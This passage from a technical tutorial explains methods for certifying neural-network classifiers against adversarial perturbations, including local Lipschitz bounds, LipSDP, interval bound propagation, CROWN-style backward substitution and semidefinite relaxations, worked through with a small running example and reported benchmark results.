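To prove it, fix R and suppose that a perturbation δ of norm at most R changes the decision to class j, so that mⱼ(x + δ) ≤ 0. Integrating the gradient along the segment from x to x + δ gives

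mⱼ(x + δ) = mⱼ(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇mⱼ(x + tδ)·δ dt.

The integral must therefore be at most −mⱼ(x). By Hölder's inequality, the integrand is at least −‖δ‖_p ‖∇mⱼ(x + tδ)‖_q, which is at least −‖δ‖_p Lⱼ(R) because the whole segment lies in the ball. Hence ‖δ‖_p ≥ mⱼ(x)/Lⱼ(R). The argument does not cover perturbations larger than R, so the guarantee is capped at R. A larger ball raises this cap but may include steeper gradients. Since the argument holds for every R, choosing the best R gives the theorem.

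For a linear classifier, Lⱼ(R) equals ‖w_c − wⱼ‖_q for every R, so the theorem reduces to the exact formula when R is large enough not to affect the minimum.

The theorem assumes that the scores have continuous derivatives, which rules out ReLU. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extend it to ReLU networks. They prove that the largest gradient norm still gives the Lipschitz constant if the gradients at each kink include the limits of nearby gradients and all weighted averages of those limits. The derivatives that software reports at a kink can be wrong. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1, but PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0 and so computes a slope of 2 there. Jordan and Dimakis show that, for almost all choices of weights, such errors cannot occur.

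In the running example, the local theorem improves on the global constant at some inputs but not at others. At (1, 0) the margin is 1, and the global constant certifies a radius of 1/3. The second neuron has input −1.5 at this point and stays off throughout the ball of radius 1/2, so the slope in that ball is 2. The local theorem therefore certifies a radius of 1/2, which is exact because the margin is zero at (0.5, −0.5). At (1, 1) both methods certify 2/3, because a ball of that radius includes points where both neurons are on and the slope is 3.

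The theorem also uses the largest slope along the segment instead of the average. The slope is 2 within a distance of 1/6 from (1, 1) and at most 3 beyond that. For r > 1/6, the margin at distance r is therefore at least 2 − 2/6 − 3(r − 1/6), which is positive for r < 13/18 ≈ 0.72.

### A bound for one hidden layer

To use the theorem, one needs an upper bound on the gradient over the whole ball. Hein and Andriushchenko derive one in ℓ2 for networks with a single hidden layer. Let uᵣ be the input weights of neuron r and vᵣ the difference between its output weights for classes c and j. The gradient of the margin at y is the sum of vᵣσ′(uᵣ·y)uᵣ over all neurons, and its squared length is

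Σ over r, s of βᵣₛ σ′(uᵣ·y) σ′(uₛ·y), where βᵣₛ = vᵣvₛ(uᵣ·uₛ).

Within the ball, uᵣ·y stays within R‖uᵣ‖₂ of uᵣ·x. If the slope σ′ is increasing, its smallest and largest values are at the ends of this range. The bound uses the largest slopes in the terms with positive β and the smallest slopes in those with negative β. It is valid because no term can exceed its own limit, but it may not be tight because different terms may reach their limits at different points y.

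Their experiments used 1,024 hidden neurons with the softplus activation ln(1 + e^{10z})/10, a smooth approximation of ReLU. They bounded the global constant by the product of norms, then divided the resulting certified radius for each test image by the radius from the local bound. The table gives the average ratio on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

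| Regularisation in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| dropout (switching off random neurons) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| weight decay (penalising large weights) | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The global radius was smaller in every setting, by a factor of almost eight for dropout on CIFAR-10. Cross-Lipschitz regularisation, which the paper proposed, penalises the squared differences between the classes' gradients at the training images. It flattens the margins near the data but not necessarily elsewhere, which may explain why the global bound does so poorly on the MNIST network trained this way.

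However, the global bound is faster. After computing it once, one can certify each new image from its margins alone. The local bound requires a sum over all pairs of neurons for every image, rival class and trial value of R. With more layers, computing it requires following almost every path through the network separately. For a 32-layer network, Hein and Andriushchenko report only the results of attacks.

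They conclude that global constants will be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. The measurements by Scaman and Virmaux support this for networks trained without regard to their norms, but the conclusion doesn't follow for networks trained to keep the product of norms small. Kuang and colleagues argue that penalising the product also makes it a tighter bound on the true constant. Their simple model is a chain of linear layers that together compute the identity map, for which minimising the product brings it down to 1, the true constant.

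### Computing the constant exactly

Listing activation patterns worked for two neurons, but an efficient method for large networks is unlikely to exist. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the ℓ2 constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. To see the difficulty, suppose that every output weight is 1 and every activation pattern occurs. The gradient is then the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on, so finding the steepest slope means choosing the subset of vectors with the longest sum, and n vectors have 2ⁿ subsets.

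Approximation is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis proved that, for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that no algorithm solves the logic problem 3SAT in less than exponential time.

Having few inputs helps only to a limited extent. An exhaustive search through the linear regions of a network with d inputs, ℓ affine maps and n neurons per hidden layer takes n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, up to a polynomial factor. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a search is essentially optimal under the same hypothesis, and extends the NP-hardness result for one hidden layer to every ℓp norm.

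The Lipschitz constant is easier to compute for some restricted networks. When the network's output is a convex function of its input, Froese and colleagues compute the ℓ1 constant in polynomial time and the ℓ∞ constant in time that grows exponentially only with the number of inputs. Convexity helps less for the norms in between, including ℓ2, for which *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) proves that exhaustive search remains essentially optimal even with one hidden layer.

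These results concern the worst case, and exact computation is feasible for small networks. Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, gives each ReLU a variable that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. Linear constraints describe the network's output and its gradient, and a mixed-integer solver searches for the largest gradient norm within a region of inputs. LipMIP took 69 seconds on average for networks with 60 hidden neurons that distinguish 1s from 7s in MNIST. Stopping the solver early still yields a valid upper bound.

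On a synthetic dataset, the Lipschitz constant computed with LipMIP grew during training under every method tested. Adversarial training limited it most. The constant was larger with a penalty on the squared weights than without one, so small weights are not a reliable sign of a small Lipschitz constant.

### Semidefinite estimates

Between the product of norms and exact search lies LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. It bounds the ℓ2 constant using a property of ReLU that the product ignores. When a ReLU's input changes by Δz, its output changes by an amount Δh between 0 and Δz, so

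Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0.

For a network with one hidden layer and margin g, suppose that some ρ and non-negative numbers λᵢ satisfy

(Δg)² + 2 Σ λᵢ Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖₂²

for all vectors Δx and Δh. The sum cannot be negative for an actual pair of inputs, so (Δg)² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖₂² and L ≤ √ρ. Since Δz and Δg are linear in Δx and Δh, the condition is that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest ρ is then a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem that standard software can solve.

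The running example is small enough to check by hand. With λ₁ = 3, λ₂ = 1.5 and ρ = 9, the right side minus the left side equals

(3Δx₁ − Δh₁ + Δh₂)² + (2Δh₁ + Δh₂ − 1.5Δx₂)² + 6.75(Δx₂)²,

which is never negative. This proves L ≤ 3 in ℓ2, and the bound is exact because the gradient (3, 0) has length 3. The product of the ℓ2 norms is about 3.26. At (1, 1), the two constants certify ℓ2 radii of 0.67 and 0.61.

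Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a stronger version with constraints that link pairs of neurons, but the lemma behind it is false for ReLU. It requires (Δz₁ − Δz₂)(Δh₁ − Δh₂) ≥ (Δh₁ − Δh₂)². If both inputs rise by 1 while the first neuron stays on and the second stays off, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. Bounds that rely on these constraints are therefore not guaranteed to hold. The version above, with one multiplier per neuron, does not rely on the lemma.

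LipSDP also ignores the biases. The function ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x) is constant when b = 0 but reaches slope 1 when b = 1, so a method that does not use b cannot prove a bound below 1 in either case. Kuang and colleagues show that this looseness can grow in proportion to the number of neurons in a layer and that it compounds with depth.

Running time is the main practical obstacle. The matrix grows with the network, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that even the faster variants scale much worse than the product of norms. One variant, ECLipsE, replaces the single large constraint with a sequence of smaller ones, one per layer. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's, and a newer method, EP-LipSDP, keeps LipSDP's optimal bound by turning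 the program into an eigenvalue problem.

Rescaling the neurons can achieve part of the same gain in less time. For a three-layer MNIST network of width 100, Kuang and colleagues found a product of 26.78. ECLipsE lowered the bound to 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Searching for the best rescaling instead lowered the product to 21.94 in 31 seconds, which is more than half the improvement in about a tenth of the time.

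Other methods restrict the estimate to a ball around the input. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) sets separate slope limits for each neuron, so a neuron that cannot switch on within the ball can have slope 0. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) tracks which neurons output zero and applies its bound to AlexNet and VGG-16, a larger image classifier. Its certified radii for these networks were the largest known at the time.

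Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP's exact values to measure the errors of several estimators. They tested MNIST networks on ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1, and smaller networks with ten inputs on the whole unit cube. LipLP relaxes LipMIP by letting the on/off variables take fractional values. FastLip, by Weng and colleagues, bounds the gradient using the neurons that cannot switch within the region.

| Method | Error, MNIST balls | Time, MNIST balls | Error, unit cube |
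|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 0% | 69 s | 0% |
| LipLP | +39% | 0.2 s | +362% |
| FastLip | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% |
| LipSDP | +114% | 21 s | +39% |
| Product of norms | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |
| Largest gradient at random points | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% |

The two local methods gave the most accurate upper bounds on the small balls, but they were far worse than LipSDP on the unit cube, probably because many more neurons can switch in such a large region. LipSDP was at a disadvantage on the balls because it bounds an ℓ2 constant over all inputs, while the test concerned the ℓ∞ constant within a region. Sampling gradients underestimated the constant in both tests, and dividing the margin by an underestimate can produce a false certificate.

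### What norm-constrained ReLU networks cannot represent

One can keep the product of norms below a chosen limit during training instead of estimating the Lipschitz constant of a finished network. For ReLU networks, however, this constraint also rules out some functions whose true Lipschitz constant is within the limit.

The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the product of the layers' norms is then 2, and no other ReLU network with one hidden layer that computes |x| has a smaller product. To see why, let neuron i have input weight wᵢ and output weight aᵢ. For large positive x, only neurons with positive wᵢ affect the slope, so their products aᵢwᵢ must add up to 1. For large negative x, only neurons with negative wᵢ affect it, so their products must add up to −1. The absolute values |aᵢwᵢ| therefore total at least 2, and by Hölder's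 inequality the product of the layers' norms is at least this total.

Huster, Chiang and Chadha drew attention to this limitation in 2018. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved more generally in 2019 that a ReLU network must be affine if every weight matrix has ℓ2 norm at most 1 and the output's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere.

The proof follows the gradient backward from the output. The gradient starts as the last layer's weight vector. Each step either multiplies it by a transposed weight matrix or sets the coordinates of the neurons that are off to zero. No step can lengthen it, so if its final length is 1, no step can have shortened it. Zeroing a nonzero coordinate would shorten it, so every coordinate that a ReLU zeroes must already be zero. The gradient is therefore the same whichever neurons are on.

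Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed activations that sort their inputs instead of setting some of them to zero. FullSort sorts all of a layer's coordinates, and MaxMin sorts them in pairs. Sorting only rearranges coordinates, so it does not shorten the gradient. A MaxMin network can represent |x| with weight matrices whose norms have a product of 1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and output weights of (1, −1)/√2 give |x|.

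Kuang and colleagues propose replacing each coordinate with its cosine and its sine. This also preserves the gradient's length, because the squares of the two slopes add up to 1. They tested these activations on autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They limited the Lipschitz constant to 1 in a norm learned during training. A perfect autoencoder reproduces every image and therefore needs a constant of at least 1, so its activations cannot reduce the slope. The table gives the mean squared pixel error on the MNIST training images, in thousandths. The baseline is principal component analysis (PCA), the best possible affine method.

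| Method | 16 numbers per image | 128 numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 27.29 | 4.29 |
| ReLU, product of norms penalised | 28.29 | 6.02 |
| FullSort | 27.30 | 6.59 |
| MaxMin | 27.29 | 4.27 |
| Cosine and sine | 22.66 | 3.38 |

The ReLU autoencoder did worse than PCA at both sizes. The MaxMin autoencoder barely improved on PCA, although sorting lets a network represent functions that are not affine. The cosine and sine network had 17% less error than PCA when both used 16 numbers, and 21% less when both used 128. These figures come from a single random seed.

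## Multilayer perceptrons: bounds carried through each ReLU

A Lipschitz constant bounds a network's slope with a single number. The methods below instead bound the values each neuron can take, layer by layer, when the input stays inside the perturbation ball. They can then treat a ReLU exactly if its input cannot change sign inside the ball, and approximate only the others.

### Carrying intervals forward

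Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lower limit and an upper limit. Suppose the inputs h to a layer lie between l and u, coordinate by coordinate. A neuron's value is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. Let W⁺ contain the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, split the weights by sign in this way, which gives

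lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,  upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The next step is to apply the activation function to both limits, as Tang (2022) describes in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*. ReLU never decreases, so this just replaces negative limits with zero. Repeating the two steps gives each layer a box that contains every value the layer can take, and the last box gives a lower limit on the margin. The computation takes only two forward passes through the network, according to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019).

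For the running example at (1, 1) with ε = 1/2, the limits are:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| z₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 3 |
| z₂ = −2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| ReLU(z₁) | 1 | 3 |
| ReLU(z₂) | 0 | 1 |
| g = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) | 0 | 3 |

For other values of ε, z₁ is at least 2 − 2ε and z₂ is at most 3ε − 0.5. When 1/6 ≤ ε ≤ 1, both of these limits are non-negative, and

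g ≥ (2 − 2ε) − (3ε − 0.5) = 2.5 − 5ε.

This is positive for ε < 1/2, so IBP certifies a radius of 1/2, compared with 1/3 from the product of the norms. In ℓ∞, IBP is never worse than the product. If a layer's limits differ from its actual values at x by at most D, the next layer's limits differ from its values by at most D times the largest row sum of absolute weights, and that row sum is the next layer's factor in the product.

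The IBP bound is still quite loose here. The lowest value of z₁ requires x₂ = 1 − ε, while the highest value of z₂ requires x₂ = 1 + ε. No input satisfies both, but IBP stores the two ranges separately and so discards the fact that z₁ and z₂ share x₂. Where both neurons are on, x₂ cancels and the margin is 3x₁ − 0.5, which falls by at most 3 for each unit of ε, while the IBP bound falls by 5.

This loss also occurs in purely affine networks, so the ReLUs are not its cause. If two neurons copy the input x and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is always 0, but IBP gives it a range of −2ε to 2ε. The error compounds as layers are added. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, computed such layerwise ranges for a network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and random weights. Over a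 ball of radius 0.05, the first output actually varied between 1.81 and 1.85, while its layerwise range ran from −11.68 to 13.47, about 600 times as wide.

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) also acknowledge that IBP can be quite weak on networks in general. They use it because training can adapt a network to the bound (discussed in a later section).

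### Enclosing one ReLU between lines

We can preserve the dependence on x₂ by describing each neuron's output as a function of its input instead of as a range. Let z be the input to a ReLU, h its output, and l and u the lower and upper bounds on z within the ball. If l ≥ 0, the neuron stays on and h = z. If u ≤ 0, it stays off and h = 0. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation.

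The graph of an unstable ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). Since ReLU is convex, the straight line joining the two ends never falls below the graph:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

No other line above the graph is lower anywhere between l and u, because every such line must pass on or above both end points.

Any line αz with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 is a valid lower bound on h, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Setting α to 0 and 1 gives h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, which together imply all the other lower bounds. Adding the upper line gives the triangle relaxation, with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, since its corners lie on the graph and any convex region containing them contains the whole triangle.

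The relaxation is loosest at z = 0, where the upper line reaches u|l|/(u − l) but the true output is 0. This gap depends on how evenly the range straddles zero as well as on its width. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron with range [−2, 18] and one with range [−4, 4]. The largest gap is 1.8 for the first and 2 for the second, although the first range is 2.5 times as wide.

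### Substituting backward to the input

Weng and colleagues turn these lines into a bound on the margin by starting at the output and working backward. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To bound it from below, replace each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is linear in the inputs to that layer's ReLUs. Those inputs are affine functions of the previous layer's outputs, so substitute them and collect the coefficients. Repeating this for each layer ends with a vector a and a number d such that

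g(x + δ) ≥ a·(x + δ) + d for every δ in the ball.

The right side is a linear classifier. By the dual-norm argument, its smallest value over the ball is

a·x + d − ε‖a‖_q.

The vector a generally changes with ε because the limits l and u depend on ε. Finding the largest certified radius therefore requires a search over ε.

In the running example with ε = 1/2, the first neuron is always on and the second has limits −2 and 1. The upper line for the second neuron is (z₂ + 2)/3, so

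g ≥ z₁ − (z₂ + 2)/3 = (5/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ − 5/6.

At (1, 1) the right side equals 3/2. The ℓ1 norm of its coefficients is 7/3, so a perturbation of size 1/2 can lower it by at most 7/6, to 1/3. IBP gave 0 for the same ball. The bound improves because we collect the coefficients of x₂ before choosing the worst input, so the 1 from the first neuron and the −1/3 from the second partly cancel. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains the advantage of backward substitution over IBP the same way, since IBP pushes independent ranges forward.

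For general ε between 1/6 and 1, the upper line has slope s = (3ε − 0.5)/(6ε), and the linear bound is

g ≥ (1 + 2s)x₁ + (1 − s)x₂ − s(1 + 3ε).

Its value at (1, 1) is 2 − 3εs, and the ℓ1 norm of its coefficients is 2 + s. The smallest value over the ball is therefore

2 − 3εs − ε(2 + s) = 2 − 2ε − 4εs = 7/3 − 4ε.

This certifies a radius of 7/12, or about 0.58. The exact Lipschitz constant certified a larger radius of 2/3, but we found that constant by listing every activation pattern.

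The calculation also gives the input where the linear bound is lowest. For an ℓ∞ ball, each coordinate of this input is at one end of its range, determined by the sign of its coefficient. At ε = 7/12 the input is (5/12, 5/12), where the linear bound is 0 but the network's actual margin is 3/4. The second neuron outputs 1/12 there, while the upper line allows 5/6. Li and colleagues use such inputs, which they call spurious counterexamples, to decide which unstable neuron to split into on and off cases during branch and bound.

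### Choosing the lower line

The unstable neuron in the running example has a negative output weight, so the bound on g uses only its upper line and is 7/12 for every choice of lower line. In larger networks, some unstable neurons have positive coefficients, and the slope α of the lower line then affects the bound.

Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, α = u/(u − l). The upper and lower bounds then have the same coefficients, so one backward computation gives both. The two parallel lines enclose a parallelogram instead of a triangle. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) identify the same choice in the DeepZ and Neurify methods.

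The parallelogram includes negative outputs, which a ReLU cannot produce, so Fast-Lin can be looser than IBP. For the running example at ε = 1/2, Fast-Lin's upper bound on g is 10/3, while IBP gives 3, which is exact. Tang points out that a method can intersect the two boxes at each layer, taking the larger lower limit and the smaller upper limit for every neuron.

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, chooses the lower slope separately for each neuron, setting α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For negative z the vertical gap is α|z|, with area αl²/2, and for positive z it is (1 − α)z, with area (1 − α)u²/2. The total area is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. DeepPoly, another verification method,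 also allows the lower and upper lines to have different slopes.

Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on a four-layer MNIST network and a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, each with 1,024 neurons per layer. CROWN's certified radii were 19% to 21% larger on MNIST and 26% larger on CIFAR-10, but CROWN took roughly twice as long.

The smallest area does not always give the best bound, because the best slope also depends on the rest of the network. For example, in the function ReLU(x) − ¼ReLU(x + 1) with x between −1 and 1, the second neuron is always active, so replacing the first with αx gives the lower bound (α − ¼)x − ¼. The smallest value of this bound is −¼ − |α − ¼|.

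| Slope α | Choice | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CROWN's rule | −1 |
| 1/2 | Fast-Lin | −0.5 |
| 0 | horizontal line | −0.5 |
| 1/4 | best slope | −0.25 |

The true minimum is −0.25, at x = 0, so the best slope makes the bound exact. CROWN's rule gives the worst bound in the table.

α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables and searches for good values. It computes the output bound, uses the gradient to adjust the slopes, moves any slope that has left the interval from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end, and repeats. Every slope in the interval gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without making the certificate unsound. As *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the best slopes for a lower bound may differ from those for an upper bound, so α-CROWN optimises two separate sets. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint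 Source-Channel Coding* (2026), T steps of this search cost T full backward passes, and DeepPoly is the case with no steps and a fixed rule that sets each slope to 0 or 1.

### The same bound from linear programming

Wong and Kolter reached almost the same procedure from a different direction. They kept the whole triangle for each unstable neuron, written as three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, (u − l)h ≤ u(z − l).

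These, together with the affine maps and the limits on the input, define a linear program that minimises the margin. The program has at least one variable for each neuron, so running a solver for every image and rival class takes too long on a large network.

Every linear program that minimises something has a dual program that maximises something else, and any feasible point of the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. A certificate therefore needs only one feasible point of the dual, not the optimal one. Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through a modified network produces such a point. In the notation used here, the pass starts with the negative of the output weights and multiplies by the transposed weight matrices, as ordinary backpropagation does. At each neuron it then does the following:

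- If the neuron is always off, the entry becomes 0.
- If the neuron is always on, the entry stays the same.
- If the neuron is unstable, a positive entry is multiplied by u/(u − l) and a negative one by a free number α between 0 and 1.

This is backward substitution with the signs reversed. The factor u/(u − l) is the slope of the upper line, and α is the slope of the lower line. In the running example, the pass ends with the vector (−1 − 2s, −1 + s), the negative of the coefficients found above, and the bound is again 7/3 − 4ε.

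Wong and Kolter fixed every α at u/(u − l), which makes the whole pass linear. Weng and colleagues noted that this choice makes the procedure for computing each layer's bounds identical to Fast-Lin's. Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines for speed, whereas Wong and Kolter justified the same slope by analyzing the dual.

Salman and colleagues proved that the linear program and its dual have the same optimal value, so for fixed limits l and u on the hidden neurons, optimising the slopes can give a bound as tight as the linear program's, but no tighter. The running example has only one unstable neuron, and the margin depends only on that neuron's upper line, so the linear program also certifies exactly 7/12. A later section covers theorems on how much any relaxation that treats neurons separately can achieve.

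### Limits for every hidden layer

Every upper line depends on the limits l and u of its neuron, so a method must compute these limits for every hidden layer before it can bound the margin. In the first layer, each neuron's input is an affine function of x, so the dual norm gives its exact range over the ball. For later layers, Weng and colleagues work forward one layer at a time, treating each neuron as if it were the network's output and bounding its input using the lines from all earlier layers.

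Errors grow in this recursion. Suppose we add a hidden neuron with input z₃ = g − 0.5 to the running example. Over the ball of radius 1/2, g ranges from 1 to 3, so z₃ is always positive and its ReLU changes nothing. But backward substitution guarantees only that g ≥ 1/3, which gives z₃ a lower limit of −1/6, so the method has to treat the neuron as unstable. Its upper line then lies up to 0.16 above the ReLU, although no approximation was necessary. With IBP's limits, the lower limit on z₃ is −0.5 and the gap is up to 0.42. The wider range then loosens the limits in the next layer further.

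Weng and colleagues measured certified radii on MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. The table shows ℓ∞ averages over 100 images, with one randomly chosen rival class per image. The last column gives the size of the perturbations an attack found.

| Affine maps | Product of norms | Fast-Lin | Linear program | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00263 | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.00007 | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | 0.148 |
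| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.0082 | no result | 0.130 |

Fast-Lin's radius falls by almost three quarters between the first network and the last, while the attack needs perturbations of about the same size on both. This suggests, but does not prove, that the radius falls mostly because the bound gets looser, not because the networks get less robust. Solving the linear program increased the radius by about a tenth, but for the smallest network it took 20.8 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 seconds for Fast-Lin. A later section compares such bounds with exact radii.

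Most of the computation in backward substitution goes into the intermediate limits. For a network with m layers of n neurons, evaluating one input takes about mn² multiplications. Bounding all n neurons of layer k takes about kn³, because the method multiplies n × n matrices back through k layers. Summing over the layers gives the O(m²n³) that Zhang and colleagues state for CROWN. IBP needs only about mn², since it carries two vectors forward and never multiplies two matrices.

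Wong and Kolter's algorithm needs one pass through the network for each input dimension and another for each unstable neuron. They called this the part of their method that scales worst, and considered it completely infeasible for images as large as the photographs in ImageNet. Using IBP for the hidden layers and backward substitution only for the margin takes less computation, but the lines are then based on IBP's looser limits.

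The number of unstable neurons also affects how tight these methods are. If no neuron is unstable, backward substitution is exact, however many layers the network has. Wong and Kolter found that, in their random networks, the triangle relaxation closely matched the true set of outputs for small balls and became much looser for larger ones, as more neurons could switch.

### Keeping relations between neurons

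Backward substitution preserves each neuron's dependence on the input, but it still relaxes each ReLU separately. For a given x, the triangle allows a neuron's value to exceed its true value, up to the upper line, regardless of the other neurons' values. Raghunathan and colleagues proposed a relaxation that limits these errors jointly.

They start from an exact description of ReLU. The equation h = max(0, z) holds exactly when

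h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0.

The last condition forces h to equal either 0 or z, and the first two select the larger. The last condition also makes the problem non-convex, because it contains products of variables. Let v be the vector containing the number 1, the inputs and the hidden outputs, and let P = vvᵀ. Every product of two variables is an entry of P, so all the constraints are linear in P. The only non-convex requirement left is that P has rank one. Replacing it with the weaker requirement that P has no negative eigenvalues gives a semidefinite program.

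Geometrically, the relaxation replaces each number with a vector, each product with a dot product, and the number 1 with a unit vector e. A variable's value is the component of its vector along e. The condition h(h − z) = 0 then means that the vector h is perpendicular to h − z, so h lies on a sphere whose diameter is the vector z. The component of h along e is therefore at most (z·e + |z|)/2, where |z| is the length of z. The output can exceed its true value only to the extent that z is longer than its component along e.

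Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the effect with two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs lie between −ε and ε. They seek an upper bound on h₁ + h₂, whose true maximum is 2ε.

| Method | Upper bound on h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|
| IBP | 4ε |
| Triangle relaxation | 3ε |
| Semidefinite relaxation | (1 + √2)ε ≈ 2.41ε |

IBP allows each neuron to reach 2ε separately. The triangle's upper lines are (x₁ + x₂ + 2ε)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2ε)/2, which add up to x₁ + 2ε and so to at most 3ε. In the semidefinite relaxation, x₁ and x₂ are vectors of length at most ε, and the sum is at most

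x₁·e + (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/2.

The first term is at most ε. The squared lengths |x₁ + x₂|² and |x₁ − x₂|² add up to 2|x₁|² + 2|x₂|², which is at most 4ε². The two lengths therefore total at most 2√2 ε, which gives the bound in the table. The two neurons' errors are limited jointly, so a larger error in one leaves less room for error in the other. In the running example, solving the relaxation numerically certifies a radius of about 0.75 at (1, 1), compared with 0.58 for the triangle.

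For a single ReLU, the triangle is tighter than the semidefinite relaxation, but the semidefinite relaxation can be tighter when many neurons depend on the same inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for upper bounds on the sum of the outputs of a hidden layer with m neurons, d inputs between −1 and 1, and random weights of 1 or −1. At x = 0 every neuron outputs 0, but the triangle's upper line allows each one to output d/2, so the linear program's bound is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the linear program's bound is larger by a factor that grows in proportion to √d.

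They also tested both relaxations on 1,000 MNIST images at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, using networks that had each received a different kind of robust training. The table gives the share of images that each method failed to certify, with the error rate under attack for comparison.

| Network and training | Attack | Semidefinite | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, trained with a gradient bound | 15% | 20% | 97% |
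| One hidden layer, trained with the linear program's bound | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Three hidden layers, adversarial training | 9% | 18% | 100% |

For the last network, both relaxations used IBP to bound the hidden layers, and those loose bounds may partly explain the linear program's failure. That explanation doesn't apply to the first two networks, because IBP is exact for a single hidden layer. The semidefinite relaxation also needs good intermediate bounds. When Raghunathan and colleagues removed the constraints that used them, it failed to certify more than 90% of the images.

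The semidefinite program is more precise but slower, taking about 25 minutes per image against 5 minutes for the linear program. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that such semidefinite programs need about n² variables for a layer of n neurons and take time roughly proportional to n³. They describe the method as prohibitive for networks with more than 10,000 neurons.

SDP-CROWN brings some of the tightness of semidefinite relaxations to linear bound propagation for ℓ2 perturbations. Ordinary bound propagation chooses its lines using a separate range for each coordinate, which in effect encloses the n-dimensional ℓ2 ball in a box whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For example, suppose we want an upper bound on the sum of ReLU(xᵢ) over a ball of radius ρ around 0. The upper line for each coordinate is (xᵢ + ρ)/2, so the lines sum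 to Σxᵢ/2 + nρ/2. But ReLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ/2 + |xᵢ|/2, and the absolute values add up to at most √n ρ within the ball. The constant can therefore shrink from nρ/2 to √n ρ/2 without changing the slopes. SDP-CROWN finds such constants with one additional parameter per layer.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons. It certified 63.5% of the images, compared with 47.5% for the product of the layers' norms and 2.5% for α-CROWN. Although α-CROWN tracks every neuron, it did much worse on this network than the product of norms, a crude global bound, because it replaced the ball of allowed perturbations with a box.

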